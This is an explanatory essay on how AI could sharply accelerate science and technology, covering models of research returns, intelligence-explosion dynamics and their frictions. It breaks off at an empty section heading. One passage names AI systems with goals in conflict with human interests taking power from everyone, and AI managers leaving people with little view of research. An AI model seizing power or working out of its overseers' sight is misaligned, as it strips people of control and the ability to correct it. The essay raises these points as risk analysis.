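# A sudden, AI-driven acceleration of science and technology: what it would involve and how it could become a catastrophe

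## What a sudden acceleration of science and technology would be

A sudden acceleration of science and technology is a rise in the pace of discovery and invention large enough to notice within a few years. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause one. The number of people able to do research limits how fast most fields move, and that number grows by a few per cent a year. AI systems that could do the same thinking would ease this limit, since a company can copy software and run it on as many machines as it can pay for. Many of those who expect this acceleration also think it is one way AI could lead to a catastrophe.

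A common yardstick is a "century in a decade", meaning that a hundred years of progress at the recent average pace happens in ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. On that calendar, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925 and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The exercise speeds up everything equally, including politics. A real acceleration would be uneven, because people would still think, learn and negotiate at their current speed, and parliaments and courts would keep their current timetables.

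### Fast, accelerating and infinite

Progress can be fast without accelerating. Suppose a technology's performance has been doubling every thirty-five years and then begins to double every three and a half. Progress is now ten times as fast, so a century's worth takes a decade. If the doubling time then stays at three and a half years, the acceleration has ended, and ordinary exponential growth continues at the higher rate. For acceleration to continue, each doubling must take less time than the one before.

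Mathematicians reserve the word "singularity" for something more extreme, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and the curve reaches infinity when those twenty years end.

Growth can stay finite at every date even if its doubling times keep shrinking. If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the curve keeps getting steeper but never reaches infinity on any date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord draws attention to this middle case and argues that recent models of AI progress have failed to distinguish it from growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field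 expects a real quantity to become infinite. A model with a singularity may describe a process well over a wide range, until some limit that the model leaves out begins to constrain it.

The best-known singularity of this kind was predicted in November 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula implied that the world population's doubling time would fall from about thirty years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, but it matched the real figures only until the 1990s.

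The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster did not take the prediction of an infinite population literally either, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960). But population growth really had been speeding up for a very long time, and it stopped speeding up when families began to have fewer children. A close fit to two millennia of data gave no warning of this change, because the data contained no information about how long the process that produced them would continue.

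### From a remark of von Neumann's to three explosions

The word "singularity" had entered the subject a little earlier through the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer. In an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity", a point after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines in that sentence. Von Neumann's own published concern was with politics. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann (1955) observed that even smaller technological changes than those then expected had always transformed political and social relationships.

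The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for such an acceleration in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was in favour of it and held that human survival depended on building the machine early. In the same passage, he wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers have worried a great deal about that condition.

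In his lecture *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism. Vinge thought von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge himself considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity. Such minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale. Without them, Vinge foresaw only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast Good's paragraph as a question about growth rates, asking what return a mind gets from using its thinking to improve its thinking.

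By 2021 a less demanding version of the idea had appeared, in which a collection of AI systems that can automate the human part of research is enough, and no single machine has to outclass humanity. This shifted attention from how clever one machine might become to how much research AI could do in total. MacAskill and Moorhouse build on that version and separate three developments that earlier writers had tended to treat as one.

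An intelligence explosion, in later usage, is a sharp acceleration in AI progress that occurs because AI does the work of improving AI. A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the pace of invention across many fields, from materials to medicine. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build more machines with little human labour.

AI systems could take over the work of AI research and develop successors that are more capable and cheaper to run. Their owners would then have an enormous supply of research labour, and could put some of it to work on chemistry, engineering and robotics. Extra machines have always been of little use to manufacturers without extra people to operate them, and better robots would remove that constraint. Robots could build more robots, as well as power stations and chip factories. The new chips would train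 and run more AI.

Each step in this sequence can fail to lead to the next, and a later step can happen without the earlier ones. Good's loop might stall if each generation of AI found smaller improvements than the last; MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that improvements in software alone would keep accelerating. Their more cautious projection leaves out that loop but still results in a technology explosion, because steady gains in hardware and efficiency keep enlarging the AI workforce. An intelligence explosion could also change little outside computing for some time, if its products had to wait for clinical trials and building permits.

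### How economists model the pace of progress

Whether more research labour would produce a faster pace, and how much faster, depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In the form that Ord gives, it reads:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is research effort, the total thinking work put into research, measured in human-researcher equivalents. The constant δ (delta) represents the productivity of each researcher. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

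λ is at most 1 and captures what economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's results and spend effort on coordination. If λ equals 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is one half, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes four times as many.

β is greater than 0 and captures "fishing out": people catch the easy ideas first. Its effect is easiest to see in percentage growth, which comes from dividing both sides of the equation by A. The right-hand side becomes δ · L^λ · A^(−β), and this falls as A rises. Take a fixed staff of researchers. With β at zero they would improve technology by the same percentage every year for ever. With β at 1 they add the same absolute amount every year, so that by the time technology has doubled, its percentage growth has halved.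 With β above 1 even the absolute additions get smaller.

Steady exponential progress therefore requires a growing research workforce, and progress slows if the workforce stops growing. For the percentage growth of A to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. For illustration, if λ is one half and β is 1, a workforce that grows by 4 per cent a year yields technology that improves by 2 per cent a year.

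The evidence for fishing out is strong. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising while output per researcher fell. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip. Maintaining that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

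Sceptics can fairly cite that figure. Many new researchers, human or artificial, would face the same growing difficulty, and part of their effort would go into keeping progress from slowing. But the gains in chips were also large. Transistor counts rose about a million-fold over forty years, by the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse use. That is roughly twenty doublings, while an 18-fold rise in research effort is a little over four. Even as chips became much harder to improve, nearly five doublings in transistor count accompanied each doubling of research effort. Other fields may not see such large returns.

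AI enters the equation through L. In Jones's account, technology has always increased research effort slowly, because better farming and medicine supported more people, some of whom had ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the very long run growth rates had risen roughly in proportion to population, as such a feedback loop would predict. Falling birth rates weakened the loop in the twentieth century and also made population diverge from von Foerster's curve. AI would let technology increase research effort faster, without waiting for people to be born and educated. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the ten years.

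Jones's equation has no term for laboratories, test equipment or the months a cell culture takes to grow, so it treats research as if thinking were the only input. There is also no agreed unit for A. Ord points out that this problem is worse with AI, since A might stand for how intelligent a system is or for how cheaply it runs, and many modellers choose cheapness because they can measure it. The equation is a sound guide to which quantities matter, but a much less reliable source of dates or exact speeds.

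### How faster invention could end in catastrophe

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress to bring longer healthy lives and material abundance, and they say they are not claiming that a fast century would be worse than a slow one. Faster progress is not a disaster in itself, but they and others worry that it could go wrong in three ways.

Research could yield a destructive invention, such as an engineered pathogen or a cheap swarm of armed drones, before anyone has a defence against it. Change could also come too fast for governments, leaving them weeks to settle matters that used to take years of argument and correction. Finally, the acceleration could give control to a few people or to AI itself. A ruler with an automated army and civil service would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests might take power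 from everyone.

These dangers can make one another worse, for instance when a government that fears a rival's next weapon gives its own AI systems more authority so that it can react in time. Defences would also improve faster, and an optimist can reasonably hope that they would keep up. Ord is less hopeful about AI speeding up AI research, because AI capabilities would probably advance faster than safety research, company deliberation and public understanding.

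The next questions are what would happen if AI did much of the world's research, and whether anyone can know that before knowing when it will happen.

Past forecasts give some reason to separate the question of when an acceleration might happen from the argument that one could. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, which has not yet passed. Good's wrong forecast does not refute his argument about machines that design machines, because that argument doesn't depend on a date. Timing could still change the outcome. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if developers find many of the possible improvements in AI software early, fewer will remain for AI systems doing research to find quickly later, and the fastest years might be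 slow enough for institutions to keep up.

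## What AI would have to do in research, and how much of it

Jones's equation represents research effort as a single number, L. Some of the ways AI can contribute to research barely change L. For example, a program that predicts the shape of a protein makes a biologist more productive. But a program that can do the biologist's whole job increases L by adding another biologist, and its owner can then run a million copies.

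### From tool to manager

AI's most familiar role in research is as a tool. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) treats it as an aid to searching through combinations. Chemists could never make and test every possible molecule, but a trained model can pick out a few worth trying. AI helps more with designing things than with thinking of new questions, and its benefits differ between biology, which is rich in data, and physics, which has few unexplained observations.

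The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. It has predicted more than 200 million of them, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that finding them in the laboratory would have taken millions of researcher-years. Laboratory methods do, however, also reveal things about a protein that AlphaFold does not predict. Few other tools do nearly as much. An article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, cites a comparison in which scientists who used generative AI published about 30 per cent more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who did not.

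In Jones's equation, a gain of that kind raises δ, the productivity of each researcher, and leaves L unchanged. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including some who were designing the next photocopier. But this was a one-time saving, and research did not keep getting faster.

AI becomes a worker when researchers hand over a whole task and look only at the result. In the study of computer systems, researchers now have software that repeatedly writes, tests and rewrites a candidate program. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a load-balancing problem in which OpenEvolve, one such program, produced a better algorithm than the best one known. People often stop after a breakthrough, but the software kept trying variations, and the small gains added up. In another case, on repairing faulty measurement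 data, the AI's attempts were imperfect but led the researchers to a better algorithm of their own. People still choose the problem, and the paper compares these programs to a virtually unlimited supply of assistants who, like junior researchers, do best with a clear specification and a well-defined goal.

A full substitute does the entire job, including the choice of problem. This is the role that could make L grow very fast, because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computation but running another copy takes little. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that in 2025 OpenAI had enough hardware to run about seven million AI workers with the abilities of its GPT-5 model. The world has about ten million scientists. GPT-5 could not do everything a scientist does, so seven million copies would not have come close to doubling the scientific workforce. The number of copies matters less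 than how much of a researcher's job each one can do, and hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that the data centres under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

AI could also manage research by dividing a project among other AI systems, comparing their results and deciding what to try next. At present, a professor supervises doctoral students, who may in turn supervise AI assistants. If people had to do all the supervising, the number of results they could read would limit how many AI workers were worth running. AI managers would remove that limit and could also direct human laboratory staff, but people would see much less of what was happening in the research.

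### PASTA

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, coined the term PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It refers to AI, whether one system or a collection of them, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

Karnofsky sketched how developers might build AI that could advance science. In principle, they could train a single AI by having it propose experiments and designs and having a panel of people rate how much each proposal sped up science. He called this wildly impractical and meant it only to illustrate the idea. More plausibly, developers would train different systems for different jobs, such as writing papers, criticising blueprints or designing manufacturing processes. Some systems would learn to judge whether a paper was original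 or contained errors, and their judgments would help train the systems that write papers. Others would learn to allocate the work.

He introduced the term partly to avoid arguments about "artificial general intelligence", usually taken to mean AI that can do whatever a human mind can. He reasoned that AI only has to relieve the shortage of minds working on new ideas, whatever else it is bad at. A collection of systems that could run a materials laboratory but could not teach a kindergarten class or sell a house would still qualify as PASTA. PASTA would not have to become cleverer than people, either. If it were only as good as people at making more PASTA, the number of systems could grow quickly, and so could the number of ideas they produce.

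The word "all" is the weak point. Research includes ordering supplies, repairing equipment, persuading colleagues and noticing that a sample looks wrong, so a system that automated all of it would need a range of abilities perhaps nearly as wide as general intelligence. PASTA would be much easier to build if it only had to automate almost all of these activities. We can calculate how much difference the last few make.

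### Why the last tasks matter

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a rule about how much faster a program runs when only part of it can use extra processors. The same rule applies to any job with a fast part and a slow part:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that goes to tasks AI can take over, and s is how many times faster AI does them. If a project used to last 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster, that part now takes 0.9 days. The other 10 days remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs about 9 times faster. If AI does 99 days' worth at the same speed, the project takes 1.99 days and runs about 50 times faster.

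| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | no limit |

If AI does 90 per cent of the work in a research project at 100 times human speed, making it infinitely fast would speed up the project only slightly. Having it do another 9 per cent of the work at the original speed would increase the project's speed more than fivefold. To achieve a tenfold acceleration, which would fit a century of progress into a decade, AI working at 100 times human speed would have to do about 91 per cent of the work.

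Tasks may also speed up by different amounts. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) includes a questionnaire about maximum speed-ups of about 100 times for thinking tasks and 25 times for physical ones, figures drawn from optimistic scenarios. At those speeds, a project whose time is split equally between the two would run 40 times faster. If a tenth of its time instead went on something that does not speed up at all, such as waiting for patients' symptoms to develop, and the rest were split equally as before, the project would run only about 8 times faster.

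Amdahl's rule assumes that the slow part takes as long as before. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lets a research organisation reallocate its budget, which allows a much larger speed-up. In his model, if AI becomes infinitely good at 90 per cent of the tasks that people now do, research can become up to 225 times faster. A factor of ten comes from removing nine-tenths of the human tasks, as in Amdahl's rule. Another factor of ten comes from moving all the people who did those tasks to the remaining tenth. The last factor, 2.25, comes from equipment, because the existing machines also become infinitely productive and the money spent on them can go to hiring people.

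On the same assumptions, a tenfold acceleration becomes possible once AI takes over about half of the human tasks, though at that threshold AI would have to be infinitely productive. The more tasks it takes over, the less productive it has to be. At 60 per cent, a hundredfold improvement in the productivity of research machines is enough, and at 80 per cent a tenfold improvement is enough.

Whether half or nine-tenths is closer to the truth depends on the kind of work left to humans. A laboratory can hire more people to run assays or interview patients in parallel, but if one person has to think a problem through before anyone can continue, newly available colleagues don't help. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the second case. AI agents do the routine parts of a job, the unfamiliar parts wait for human thought, and adding agents does not shorten the wait. An organisation could still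 use its agents to get through many more routine problems in the same time. Real projects contain both kinds of work, so Benjamin Jones's 225 is best read as an upper limit.

Benjamin Jones's evidence that slow tasks hold back fast ones comes from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which examined teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. In every field, weak inputs pulled down the result more than strong ones raised it. He also gives an example from economics, his own subject. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. Yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

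Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They find that if AI became infinitely productive at mental work that now accounts for a third of national income, output would rise by only 18 per cent, because the other two-thirds of the economy would still limit the total. By their formula, even if machines became infinitely good at 95 per cent of all tasks, output would be less than four times as large. Jones and Tonetti assume that doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another. If tasks could replace one another more easily, the gains would be much larger.

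Their history of American business nevertheless supports the emphasis on the range of tasks that machines can do. They estimate that 87 per cent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. The estimate is rough because they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when. In their projections, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 in the business-as-usual case. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can do.

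Slow tasks are less of an obstacle to a technology explosion than these figures suggest. They limit the project they belong to, but a stalled field need not stall the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a decade could bring a century's worth of progress, averaged across fields, even with none in medicine or high-energy physics, if mathematics, computer science and fields that can rely on simulation moved fast enough.

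The slow tasks may also speed up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI research, concludes that tasks which are hard to automate need not prevent an acceleration if automation spreads quickly enough. However, in Tadepalli's model of AI research, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware requires AI both to take over more tasks and to become more efficient at those it already does, and neither can make up for a lack of the other.

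### How much research effort a century in a decade needs

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI and human research effort reach parity when AI contributes as much as a second human research workforce of the same size would. For a decade beginning soon after parity to contain a century of progress, they say, research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold.

They derive it from Jones's equation, with λ set to 0.75 and β to 2.4. This value of λ means that ten times as many researchers make progress between five and six times as fast. Research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year. With these values, technology improves by 1.25 per cent a year and is about three and a half times as productive after a century.

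The calculation has two steps. To make progress ten times as fast on the first day, L^0.75 has to be ten times as large, so L must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep progress at that pace as ideas become harder to find, research effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. The total increase is 21.5 times 29, or roughly 620-fold.

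This shortcut gives too low a figure, as one can see by rearranging the equation so that every A is on the left:

A^(β−1) dA = δ · L^λ dt

Adding up both sides over time shows that the total of L^λ over a period determines how far technology advances. A decade therefore brings a century's progress if L^λ adds up to the same total over the ten years as it would over a hundred years of ordinary 4 per cent growth. The exponent β does not affect the answer, because both routes start and finish at the same levels of technology. The answer depends only on λ, the 4 per cent growth rate, and how the extra effort is spread over the decade.

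If research effort jumps at the start and then retraces the century's growth at ten times the speed, it has to grow by a further factor of about 55 (4 per cent a year for a century, compounded continuously), rather than the 29 used in the shortcut. Including the initial jump, effort must reach about 1,200 times its starting level. But nobody could multiply the world's research effort by 21 overnight. If effort grows at a steady rate instead, much of it arrives too late to produce much, so the final level has to be about 2,700 times the starting level.

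| λ | Rise needed with a jump at the start | Rise needed with steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplicated work) | 550-fold | 900-fold |
| 0.75 (the paper's value) | 1,200-fold | 2,700-fold |
| 0.5 | 5,500-fold | 27,000-fold |

The paper acknowledges that assuming an instant jump makes the requirement look smaller. It gives a more exact rate of around 100 per cent a year, or about a thousandfold over the decade, and later uses 1,000 as a round number. Under the paper's own parameters, steady growth would be about 120 per cent a year, or more than 2,000-fold over the decade. "At least 600" is therefore literally true, but anyone who takes it as the estimate will have a figure several times too low.

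The value of λ is uncertain. The figure of 0.75 follows Bloom and colleagues, and other estimates cited in the paper are above 0.5. λ might be closer to 1 for AI, because part of the apparent loss from adding human researchers could come from recruiting less able people as the profession grows, whereas every copy of a model is equally able. But copies of one model may have the same ideas more often than people with different educations do, which would lower λ.

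The projected supply of AI research effort is much larger than any of these requirements. The conservative projection in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that AI reaches parity only after training runs have stopped getting bigger, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. In this projection, better algorithms still make AI 2.5 times as efficient each year and the hardware for running it doubles each year, so AI research effort grows by a factor of 5 each year, or about ten million over a decade. (The paper's text gives ten billion in one place, which does not match its table.) Ten million is about 370 times the largest requirement in the table above.

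The projection's assumption about efficiency does not look too high so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the price of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and in September 2026 Epoch AI reported a thirteenfold fall over the previous year. But even if the projection is conservative, such a trend may not last for ten years after parity.

By the paper's calculation, even a ten-million-fold rise in research effort would produce only about three centuries' worth of progress in the decade, because most of the extra effort would go into duplicated work and harder problems. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, objects that economies have already added a great many researchers. That history is consistent with the model. Research effort rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the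 pace of progress stayed roughly the same, as the equation predicts for a rise that slow. If effort rose several thousandfold in ten years, it would for a while grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

A more serious doubt is whether thinking can replace everything else that research uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply their requirement by ten, to 10,000, to allow for laboratories, equipment and manual work. They also give an equation in which thinking accounts for 70 per cent of the inputs to research and physical resources for 30 per cent. If physical resources did not grow, steady growth in that equation would require about 80,000 times as much thinking. The conservative projection would still be more than a hundred times larger than this.

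That equation, however, assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. Under Benjamin Jones's stricter assumption, there is a point beyond which it cannot, however many copies are thinking. A footnote in the paper uses an intermediate assumption, that each doubling of research effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then gives growth of about 20 per cent a year, some 13 times the present rate, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under this assumption their case "no longer seems clear".

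A requirement of either 600 or 27,000 is small compared with ten million. The disagreement is therefore about whether the ten million would be complete researchers or systems that do most of a researcher's job and then have to wait for a person or an experiment.

### Would the change come through research at all?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI would add more to economic growth, and earn its owners more, by doing ordinary work than by doing research. They accept that AI that could automate all research would raise annual growth by at least a few percentage points even if people used it for nothing else.

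American output per hour of work has risen by about 1.9 per cent a year since 1988. Research by private firms accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and publicly funded research for about as much again, so research explains roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing methods. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on all labour as on research labour, so a machine that can replace labour has a far bigger market outside research.

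Erdil and Barnett also expect the public to live through several waves of automation before science speeds up very much. They took a standard list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and asked which needed only abstract reasoning, meaning work with language, logic or mathematics. Six did, including writing articles and applying for grants, but only one of the five most important tasks did. To manage the whole list, AI would need to use equipment, coordinate with people and keep a long project on course. They argue that by the time AI could do all that, it would already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

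The list is better evidence about the reasoning models of early 2025 than about AI agents. Handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes require hands or robots. But planning and directing studies is also marked as needing more than reasoning, and an agent with a computer and a budget could do much of that from a data centre. The remaining physical work is still a good reason to doubt that a laboratory science could be fully automated while the rest of the economy carried on as before.

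Supporters of the research-first view reply that some kinds of research are unusually easy to automate. Researchers can try many bad ideas as long as tests expose them and a good one occasionally gets through, whereas a surgeon or a driver has to be right nearly every time. If capable AI is expensive to run at first, replacing researchers would be among its first profitable uses because their salaries are high. AI research in particular involves little physical work and faces few legal restrictions, and the companies that would automate it understand it better than any other job. Erdil and Barnett doubt that automating AI research alone would achieve much without more hardware for experiments.

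The reply to their growth figures is different. The figures come from a period in which research effort grew slowly, so they cannot show what would happen if it grew a thousandfold. They also measure economic output, which is a poor guide to an invention's effect on the world. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it added to national income, and a new weapon might change the balance of power while adding almost nothing. In the web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say they do not assume that most AI will work on research. Their argument needs only a significant fraction to do so, and they focus on research because new technology has so often created new dangers.

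Erdil and Barnett may well be right about where the money will come from, but that wouldn't make a technology explosion less likely. They expect that broad automation could make economic growth at least ten times faster than today's. Their claim about the order in which jobs are automated matters more to the danger, because if AI spreads through ordinary jobs first, governments will have visible evidence of what it can do years before the pace of invention changes. 80,000 Hours describes one camp, mostly economists, that expects the acceleration to build over five to twenty years. It describes another that expects the decisive stage of AI's own improvement to take three to twelve months, while daily life still looks much the same.

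Tasks that AI cannot speed up would slow useful research, which needs every step to work, but they would offer less protection against attackers, who may need only one part of a system to fail. Charles Jones points out that some of AI's risks could arrive before its benefits if weak links delay those benefits, because AI that was superhuman at software engineering and at nothing else could still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

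## How AI research could speed itself up

Software engineering is a large part of AI research, so AI that was good at little else could still help build its successor. A company might have a fixed stock of chips and AI agents that can do the work of its research staff. The agents would suggest changes to how the company trains its models, such as a new network design or a cleaner set of training data. They would write the code and test each idea by training small models on some of the chips. Most ideas would fail, but the company would use the ones that worked in its next large training run or in further training of its current model.

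The new model may need less computing power to run, in which case the same chips can run more copies of it. It may also do work correctly that the old one got wrong. Either way, the company has more research labour to put into the next round.

Other technologies also help to improve themselves, as when engineers use computers to design faster ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan and colleagues, suggests two reasons why AI software might be different. AI could do a growing share of the research itself, and eventually all of it. The feedback is also fast, because a company can use an improved model almost at once, whereas new hardware takes years to manufacture and install. Most of the theory therefore concerns what software could achieve while the hardware stays the same.

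The AI workforce could be very large from the start. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if an AI as good as an expert cost no more to run than today's models.

### When the loop accelerates

Jones's equation shows whether such a loop would speed up or run down. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the compute that runs the AI researchers. Twice the chips, or twice the efficiency, gives twice the labour, so L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives:

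dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. But the easy ideas have now been used up, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. In this model, the amount of compute affects how fast the loop runs but not whether it accelerates.

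Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.2, so the rate doubles each time efficiency rises 32-fold, since 32^0.2 is 2. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. If the two values are swapped, the growth rate halves with each 32-fold gain, and each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. AI then keeps improving, but ever more slowly, even though it still does all the research.

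Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the accelerating example r is 1.5, so a doubling of research produces one and a half doublings of efficiency. That more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling of research takes less time than the last. In the swapped example r is about 0.67, so the workforce less than doubles and each doubling of research takes longer. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which is 1.2 in the first example and 0.8 in the second. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but their other values are not comparable.

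The values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for technology as a whole, 0.75 and 2.4, give an r of only about 0.3, so a software explosion requires AI software to be much easier to improve than technology in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI could take over all of AI research without causing an explosion, because improvements could still be too hard to find. Good was therefore mistaken to think that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

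In this model, the amount of AI labour grows. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions that could stop the loop: diminishing returns, a shortage of compute or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed time.

### Diminishing returns

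The most direct evidence on r comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill. They compared the growth of the research workforce in three areas of AI with the gains in software efficiency that followed. They measured the workforce by counting the people who published papers. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two areas include values well below 1. An earlier study of computer chess by Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put r at 0.83.

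Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how fast a fully automated loop might go. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. From that starting point, progress would become ten times faster after about 17 months, so that a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take five weeks.

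One of those inputs, a λ of 1.40, is above the maximum of 1 that Jones's equation allows. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. This makes little difference to the conclusion, but a λ above 1 suggests that the data do not separate the two exponents well. The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers begin work.

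A more important doubt is whether the past gains depended on growing compute. Companies were buying far more of it during the years that supplied the data, and some software improvements, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, help much only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli uses, retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest models. They accounted for an efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed 2,700-fold, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. If that is right, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have found much less, and the historical r is too high for a loop that runs on software alone.

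Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most ignore improvements companies make after the main training run, such as giving the model better tools. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. Ho and Whitfill say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want AI companies to run experiments to settle it.

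Even a high r must fall eventually, because there is a limit to how efficient software can be. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion once AI has taken over the research. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year (which includes growth in hardware), that equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress. Even a very fast explosion could therefore run out of improvements after the equivalent of about a decade of progress at that rate.

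### Chips for experiments

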